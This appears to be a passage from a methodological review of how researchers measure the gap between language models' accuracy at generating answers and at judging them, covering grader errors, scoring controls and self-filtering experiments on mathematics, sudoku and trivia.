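Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the grader marks 10% of the right answers wrong but accepts no wrong ones. Measured generation accuracy is then 63%. The grader labels 37 answers wrong, but 7 of them (19%) are actually right. A judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 80% rejects, on average, 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 0.35 of the 7 mislabeled ones, so its measured TNR is 24.35/37, or about 66%. Its measured TPR is still 95%, because every answer the grader accepted is right. Even a perfect judge would have a measured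 TNR of only 30/37, or 81%.

The effect of grading errors on the measured gap depends on how accurate the model is. Every row below uses the same grader and the same judge, and the gaps are calculated using balanced accuracy.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured TNR | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 75% | +47.5 | +49.2 |
| 70% | 63% | 66% | +17.5 | +17.4 |
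| 90% | 81% | 44% | −2.5 | −11.3 |

At 70%, the two errors almost cancel. At 90%, nearly half of the answers labelled incorrect are correct, so the judge seems much worse at rejecting errors than it is. This mislabelling could also explain any finding that strong models' mistakes are hard to reject, which is why Zhou and colleagues needed to recheck the answers that their first grader had rejected.

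The grader's errors don't cancel if the labels for the judge's candidate answers come from a source other than the grader, for example when an experimenter uses exam options or writes the wrong answers. The errors then lower only the generation score. In the middle row, the gap would be +24.5.

The formula for TNR also assumes that the judge and the grader make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual format leads both of them to reject some of the same correct answers, the judge will get credit for those rejections.

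### A benchmark that failed its own solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues found a large grading error while studying contamination. They were grading answers to MATH with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program for running benchmarks. When they ran it on the benchmark's own reference solutions, it scored them at about 70%.

The harness was removing the box that Math-Verify needs to recognise the expression in each reference answer. Math-Verify could then fail to extract anything from a reference answer of 9/7, and a model that answered 9/7 got no credit. The developers fixed this in August 2025 by passing on the whole solution, and the reference solutions then scored 100%. MATH scores that used Math-Verify in earlier versions of the harness may be too low. The Skywork report had described the same problem a few months before and recommended putting the reference answer back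 in a box before grading.

If the harness had also missed 30% of the correct answers that models wrote, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have scored 49%, and 41% of the answers labelled wrong would have been right. The harness misread the references, so the error would have affected the same questions for every model. Such a bug is hard to notice because all the scores would fall without the ranking looking strange.

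### Programs and language models as graders

Yan and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people checked every label. Math-Verify was 66.95% accurate on these responses, while the best language model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 95.85% accurate.

Because half of the responses are right, the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate add up to twice the share of errors. Math-Verify was 66.95% accurate overall, so it misgraded about 33% of the responses and its two rates add up to about 66%. If it accepted no wrong responses, it must have rejected about two thirds of the right ones. It was much more accurate on numbers (86%) than on text (52%), as expected of a library for comparing mathematical expressions. The 66.95% figure is therefore too low for a benchmark with numerical answers.

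The same researchers made a harder set from responses on which five language models had split three to two. Math-Verify graded 76% of these correctly, ahead of GPT-4o at 72.6%. This lead is weak evidence that it grades better, because choosing cases that divide language models gives a program an advantage over them. Both scores are also only slightly better than rejecting every response, which would score about 71% because about 71% of the responses are wrong.

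Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three grading programs on mathematics alone, using answers from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming that these agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on one challenging set of problems. The programs rejected a larger share of right answers when the answers came from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. In the table of true accuracies above, m would therefore rise from row to row, and the measured gap for the strongest model would be even further from the true gap.

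Language models used as graders more often make mistakes in both directions, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 MATH problems that gives both error rates for a program and a language model. The last four columns of the table below apply those rates to the model with 70% accuracy and the judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 80%.

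| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy | Measured TPR | Measured TNR | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 70% | 95% | 80% | +17.5 |
| Program | 10.4% | 0% | 62.7% | 95% | 65% | +17.5 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 68.7% | 84% | 53% | −0.3 |

The language model's two kinds of error nearly cancel in the generation score, which is only 1.3 points too low. But its labels are so poor that the judge's whole advantage disappears. A plausible generation score therefore doesn't show that the labels are good enough for testing a judge.

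Some model-based graders lean the other way. Gupta and Joshi cite one, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Training a model specifically for grading can help a lot outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a program accepted 22% of a sample of answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered right, while a trained grader accepted 79%. (Some of Gemini's verdicts were presumably wrong, so neither figure is exactly a rate of correct acceptances.)

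### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A grader that looks only at the final answer marks the solution correct. A judge's objection to the method would be valid, but the experimenter would count it as a false rejection.

Judging instructions don't always match how the responses were labelled. Zhou and colleagues told judges to identify any mistakes in a response, but labelled the responses by their final answers. Lu and colleagues asked judges to consider whether the reasoning was sound, but most of their labels also came from matching final answers.

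If a tenth of the right answers rest on bad reasoning, and the judge rejects 80% of those, its measured TPR falls from 95% to 87.5%. For the model with 70% accuracy, the gap is then about +14 points. Suppose the experimenter instead requires sound reasoning in both tests, with the same answers and verdicts. Generation accuracy falls to 63%, the judge's rejections of badly reasoned answers count as correct, and the gap grows to +24.5 points.

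Lucky answers are probably more common in multiple choice, where a model can guess. It can also make a wrong calculation and pick the option nearest to its result, which Ran and colleagues often observed. An experimenter who looks only at final answers can't tell how many were lucky.

The remedy is to hold the solver and the judge to the same standard. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as right only if every step is right, and a verification prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes an instruction to flag correct answers reached by flawed reasoning or guessing. An expert or another fallible model then has to grade the reasoning. Telling the judge to consider only the final answer takes much less work, but then the experiment no longer tests whether the judge can follow an argument.

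### Checking the grader

The easiest precaution is to grade the reference answers first, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. Any score below 100% means something is wrong. A perfect score is less informative, because reference answers are usually in the form the grader expects. Xin's rewrites are a harder test, and near misses such as 10,001 for 10,000 test whether the grader accepts wrong answers.

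Another common control is to send rejected answers to a second grader, as Zhou and colleagues did. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that adding a small language model after the grading program recovered about 3% of the right answers, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

The second grader has to be accurate, because most of the answers it rechecks really are wrong. In the example with 70 right answers, the program in the table mislabels about 7 answers in 100. If the language model in the table rechecked the program's rejections with the same error rates, it would correct 6 of those mistakes and introduce 10 new ones.

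An expert can also review the answers on which the judge and the grader disagree. In the first worked example, these are about 16 answers in 100 and include nearly all of the grader's 7 mistakes. This uses the expert's time efficiently, but it favours the judge. Each label the expert changes turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the judge's score can only go up, and mistakes the judge and grader share go undetected. Auditing a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common these shared mistakes are.

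Experimenters need a rule for scoring unreadable answers. Suppose a program can't find an answer in 20 of 100 outputs, and 60 of the other 80 are right. Generation accuracy is 75% if the experimenter discards the 20 unreadable outputs, but 60% if they count as wrong. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a boxed answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* counted unreadable answers to MATH as wrong in some experiments and put them in a separate category in another. Discarding unreadable answers also leaves the judge fewer answers to evaluate, and an unfinished solution may be one of the easiest to reject.

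It is better to keep cut-off and unreadable outputs and report how many there were. Solutions that hit the length limit should be counted separately from those that only failed to box the final answer, since the latter may still contain a correct answer. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) kept all such outputs and compared several grading rules on the same set. Accuracy was 43% when the program compared normalised text and 50% when it also accepted mathematically equivalent expressions.

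When the grader's error rates are known, the experimenter can solve the first formula for the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the worked example, this gives 63/0.9 = 70%, but the result is sensitive to the error rates. If the grader misses 14% of correct answers instead of 10%, the same measured accuracy implies a true accuracy of 73%. The correction also increases sampling error, because the formula divides it by 1 − m − f, the grader's J. If m + f were 66%, as it was for Math-Verify on VerifyBench, sampling error would nearly triple. The error rates should come from a human-checked sample of the same model's answers to the same benchmark, because they vary so much with the model and the type of answer.

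Asking a language model to grade each answer many times is no substitute for that sample. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models grade 250 VerifyBench responses ten times each, under three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two gradings of the same response, N gradings are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

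independent ones. On the evenly balanced responses, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten gradings were worth only 1.1 to 1.8. A model that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again.

Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the error rates from the repeated gradings alone, without human labels. A standard statistical method that treats the gradings as independent gave 95% confidence intervals for the false acceptance rate, but none of its 42 intervals contained the value based on human labels. Allowing for correlation between the gradings raised the coverage to 90% on the balanced responses. For graders that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, adding human labels improved the estimate of how many responses were right but did not help identify which ones. Such a correction can therefore improve the estimate of a model's generation accuracy without making the individual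 labels, on which the judge's score depends, any more reliable.

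## What gap remains when several controls are applied

An experimenter can remove several artifacts at once by having a judge filter a model's answers and measuring how much more accurate the remaining answers are. Accuracy before and after filtering is then measured with the same questions, answers and grader, and a judge that accepts everything produces a gain of zero. Song and colleagues measured the gap this way in 21 models from six families.

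### Filtering a model's own answers

Let f be the generator, g the judge and J(f) the generator's average accuracy. For each question x, the judge's scores change the probability of each answer y:

f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(the score g gives to y).

If the weight w is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, this formula just discards the low-scoring answers. The gap is the improvement in accuracy:

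gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In the researchers' example, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and should get $10. A model answers five times and is right three times. The judge accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy is 60% across all five answers and 66.7% across the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 points.

The filtering happens separately for each question, so a judge gains nothing by rejecting every answer to the hard questions. A second measure, the relative gap, divides each question's improvement by its room for improvement before averaging. In the example it is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

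For the main test, each model wrote 128 answers to each of about 1,320 school mathematics problems and judged every answer once. Answers and judgments had the same limit of 512 tokens. All the models were base models, and the researchers measured the gap before training any model on its accepted answers. The timing mattered because the two models they did train this way also learned the required answer format, so their accuracy rose by more than the gap.

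The models judged answers in four ways: the probability of "Correct" against "Incorrect" as the next word, a reasoned yes-or-no verdict, a reasoned score from 1 to 10, and a knockout tournament between answers. The yes-or-no verdicts gave a positive gap for 20 of the 21 models, though never more than 4.1 points. Most of these gaps are too large to be sampling error. For the largest Qwen-2 model, for instance, the gap was 2.5 points with a standard error of about 0.14.

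The next-word method was less stable. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 7B by as much as 7.4 points but lowered that of the 14B model by up to 5.6, while the tournament improved both by more than 3. The researchers used the answer key to choose the thresholds that worked best on these problems, which probably makes some gaps slightly too large, though not those based on yes-or-no verdicts, which need no threshold.

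A single judging method can also underestimate what a model can detect. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the gap was 9.0 points when only answers that passed both the next-word and the yes-or-no test were kept, compared with 7.5 for the next-word test alone and 4.0 for the yes-or-no test alone.

### Stronger judges and stronger generators

When a larger model judges its own answers, both the judge and the answers change. Song and colleagues separated the two by having models judge each other. The table shows their results for Qwen-2 with scores from 1 to 10. Gaps are in percentage points.

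| Model | Accuracy | Gap on its own answers | Relative gap on its own answers | Gap when the 72B model judges its answers | Gap when it judges the 0.5B model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.6 | 1.6% | +21.6 | +0.6 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +2.8 | 10.0% | +15.1 | +2.4 |
| 7B | 76.4% | +2.0 | 13.7% | +5.3 | +5.1 |
| 72B | 81.7% | +2.3 | 14.3% | +2.3 | +21.6 |

The last column is the best evidence that larger models are better judges, because the answers being judged stay the same. The column before it shows that the same judge helps a stronger generator less. These two trends nearly cancel when each model judges its own answers, so the ordinary gap hardly changes after the smallest model.

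Stronger generators have less room to improve, which only partly explains the decline. Filtering by the 72B model multiplied the overall odds of a right answer by about 2.6 for the smallest generator and 1.2 for the largest. Either the larger model's errors are harder to reject, or more of its questions have answers that are all right or all wrong, which no filter can improve. Zhou and colleagues' comparison on matched questions supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

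Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o filtered answers from 15 generators. The gain from filtering was largest for weak to medium generators, except on the hardest problems. With a strong generator, GPT-4o helped only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

Song and colleagues emphasise the relative gap, which grew with pretraining compute when models gave reasoned scores. They conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The evidence for a linear relationship is weak, since most families had only two to four models. In the largest family, Qwen-1.5, the relative gap fell from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4B and 7B models before rising to 15.0% at 72B.

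The relative gap would also tend to grow if judging ability stayed the same. For a question with base rate b, dividing the gain from filtering by 1 − b gives

relative gain = b × (TPR − FPR) / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR],

which rises with b for any judge that does better than chance. So some of the growth with scale may come from better solving. Judging does improve too, as the comparison on the smallest model's answers shows.

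### Sudoku and trivia

The same researchers tested the models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. They expected large gaps because a completed grid is, in theory, easy to check. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% and Llama 3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2 points, and no other base model gained more than about 0.2. The researchers suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed to check a grid and had probably seen many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked sudokus.

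On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, the gap was close to zero for every model, ranging from −2.3 to +0.8 points. Generation accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, so the models had plenty of room to improve. The researchers' explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and judging adds no further information.

### Does the gain from self-judging grow with scale?

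Lu and colleagues found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, which seems to contradict an earlier study's finding that this gain grows with scale. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used older models, and newer ones already check their work as they solve a problem.

Much of the contradiction disappears when the results are compared in the same units. Song and colleagues found that only the relative gap grew, with no clear trend in the ordinary gap, while Lu and colleagues report ordinary gains. If a model's accuracy rises from 45% to 80% while its true and false positive rates as a judge stay at 90% and 30%, the ordinary gain falls from 26 points to 12 and the relative gain rises from 47% to 62%. Both published trends would therefore appear even if the model's ability to judge did not change.

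Another difference between the studies is that verifier gain pools all the questions, so a judge can raise it by rejecting answers to hard ones. This can't explain the conflict, because it would make Lu and colleagues' gains too large, not too small. The researchers also tested the measure by letting 12 models filter each other's answers, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

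Post-training probably explains some of the remaining gap, since it made the Qwen models that Lu and colleagues tested more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When Song and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, the relative gap didn't grow steadily with size in two of three families. It did in Llama-2, but that family had only three models.

Reporting the relative gap on the same questions for each base model and its post-trained version would show how much of the fall in the gap comes from having less room for improvement. It wouldn't show whether the rest comes from self-checking or from wrong answers that the model also judges to be correct.

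### Can a model recognise facts it can't recall?

Davidson and colleagues found that models could judge invented facts before they could produce them, and that this gap closed with more exposure. They suggest that the trivia gap was near zero because those models had already had enough exposure to the facts. Generation accuracies of 6% to 46% fit poorly with that explanation, which could hold only if the models had learned almost every fact either well or not at all.

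A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the judge the right answer, while in the trivia experiment the judge saw only answers that the model had written. Suppose a model writes the right answer once in 100 attempts and, as a judge, accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Measurement | Generation accuracy | Result with judging | Gap |
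|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees supplied right and wrong answers | 1% | 80% balanced accuracy | +79 |
| Judge filters the model's own answers | 1% | 2.9% accuracy after filtering | +1.9 |

If the model never writes the right answer, filtering can't help. So a filter has the fewest right answers to choose from on facts that the model recognises but can't recall. Both findings can be true of the same model.

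The wrong answers also differed. The trivia judges saw the models' own errors, which were probably harder to reject than the altered facts in the other study. The judging method is a weaker explanation. The trivia experiment used only the next-word method, but Qwen-2 7B still had a gap of 4.7 points on school mathematics with that method. Lu and colleagues used reasoned verdicts and also found smaller gains on tests of knowledge than on mathematics and logic.

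A judge that knows more than the generator can add information. When Zhou and colleagues compared weak and strong generators on MMLU-Pro, filtering reduced the accuracy gap between them by 40–50% for many pairs. This is imperfect evidence about recall because many of the questions also require reasoning.

Davidson and colleagues also define a version of the gap in which a model judges its own answers, but their experiments used answers supplied to the model. They could test the explanation above by sampling many answers to questions about the invented facts at each stage of training and having the model filter them. If the explanation is right, the gap from filtering should appear later than the gap on supplied answers, once the model sometimes writes the right name.

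### What each study controlled

The table compares five studies that each controlled more than one artifact. A dash means that the study had no particular control.

| | Song and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | Underwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong answers | Models' own errors | Models' own errors | Models' own errors | Altered facts | Models' failed answers |
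| Base rate | Constant verdict scores zero | Constant verdict scores zero | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | One right, one wrong |
| Same answers for both scores | Yes | Yes | Only when filtering | No | No |
| Judging format | Four methods, but one for trivia | One | Two other prompts as a check | "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?" for invented facts | Choice of two |
| Author | Crossed within two families | Crossed between families | Crossed, 15 models | — | — |
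| Use of the answer key before scoring | Choosing thresholds | — | Balancing the sample | Writing the statements | Picking failed answers |
| Computation | Same length limit | Same length limit | — | Same reasoning setting | — |
| Contamination | — | Three newly generated tasks | — | Invented facts | Test for memorised names |
| Grader | Matches final answers | Matches answers or checks puzzle rules | Rechecks rejected answers | Program compared with a language model | Language models, partly checked against people |

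A shared length limit is only a weak control on computation, because the judge's tokens still add to the total.

The three studies with crossed designs tested mostly open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The only commercial model was GPT-4o, from 2024. All of these models are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the trends may not extend to those systems.

Two of the other studies used newer models. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better on average at judging answers than at generating them, but this lead mostly disappeared after correction for guessing, though not in every subject. Underwood and colleagues found that recent reasoning models could usually recognise their own failed imitations of historical texts. They suggest that reasoning may have changed the balance between generating and judging, or that historical imitation may be unusually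 hard to do and easy to criticise.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the historical result. The researchers masked obscure names in 60 passages from their sources and asked four models to fill them in, and all 240 attempts failed. Style is harder to rule out. GPT-6 Astra's answers scored 99 out of 100 for matching the period's style but only 24 for resembling human writing, so even a very strong model leaves clues that a judge could use.

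### What the controls cost

Most artifacts push the gap in a fairly predictable direction, at least in the usual experimental designs.

| Artifact | Usual effect on the measured gap | Control | Cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that are easy to reject | Raises it | Models' natural errors on matched questions | Results apply only to similar generators |
| Plain accuracy when most answers are right | Moves it towards zero or below | Balanced accuracy | No longer shows how often verdicts are right in use |
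| Guessing and clues in a list of options | Raises it | Selection among the model's own answers | Nothing to choose between when the answers agree |
| Position, labels and wording | Either direction | Several prompts and every order | More runs for each verdict |
| Judging one's own answers | Lowers it | Crossed design | Number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models |
| Stopping when the answer matches the key | Raises it | No key, and a comparison with fresh attempts | More samples |
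| A judge that solves the problem again | Raises it, especially for weak solvers | A program that compares the candidate with a second answer | One more answer per question |
| A solver that checks its drafts | Lowers it | Judging first drafts as well | Access to the solver's reasoning |
| More reasoning for the judge | Raises it | Equal token budgets | A choice about which tokens count |
| Test questions in training | Probably raises it at first, then lowers it | New or invented questions | Few questions, or artificial ones |
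| A grader that rejects right answers | Lowers it for accurate models | A second grader and a human-checked sample | Expert time |

Controls can interact. For example, replacing exam options with the model's own answers removes easy wrong answers, but it also makes the model judge its own work. Both changes shrink the gap, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily better reflect the model's ability to judge answers in general.

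### How controls distort the gap

Balancing right and wrong answers shows how well a judge tells them apart, but not how much the judge would help in practice. Suppose a model gets a question right in 62 of 64 attempts. A balanced sample of eight, drawn as Zhou and colleagues did, would contain the two wrong answers and six of the right ones. If the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the results would be as follows.

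| Answers | Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 96.9% | 98.9% | +2 |
| Balanced sample of eight | 75% | 90% | +15 |

The researchers avoided this mistake by calculating gains from all 64 answers. They used the balanced samples only to measure the judge's TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy.

Keeping only questions with both right and wrong answers is a sensible way to measure whether a judge can choose between answers to the same question, but it removes questions that the model always or never solves. If a model always solves 60 of a test's 100 questions, never solves 20 and solves the other 20 half the time, its accuracy is 70% on the whole test and 50% on the mixed questions. If its balanced accuracy as a judge on the mixed questions is 70%, that score equals its accuracy on the whole test but is 20 points higher than its accuracy on the mixed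 questions. Comparing the two scores on the mixed questions is fairer because both come from the same questions, but it describes only a fifth of the test.

Dividing by the room for improvement can give a few questions enormous weight. On the sudokus, filtering lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by only 0.84 points, but its relative gap was −36%. A single puzzle could account for nearly all of that gap. If the model solved one puzzle in 127 of 128 attempts and filtering reduced its accuracy on that puzzle to 20%, the relative change would be about −10,000%, which would lower the average over 288 puzzles by 35 points. Dividing the total improvement by the total room for improvement would avoid this, though it would give more weight to hard questions.

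Gains from filtering or best-of-N also depend on how varied the answers are. Song and colleagues found smaller gains at a lower sampling temperature, probably because the answers varied less. They also trained models repeatedly on answers the models had accepted, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Over those rounds, Qwen-1.5 7B became less likely to produce even one right answer in a large number of attempts. This loss of variety also happened with a 72B judge, but not when the answer key decided which answers to keep. It probably happened because the judges accepted some wrong answers and training made the model repeat them.

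A gap of zero after training therefore doesn't show that the model has become a worse judge. An experimenter could check by measuring how well the trained model filters the answers it gave before training.
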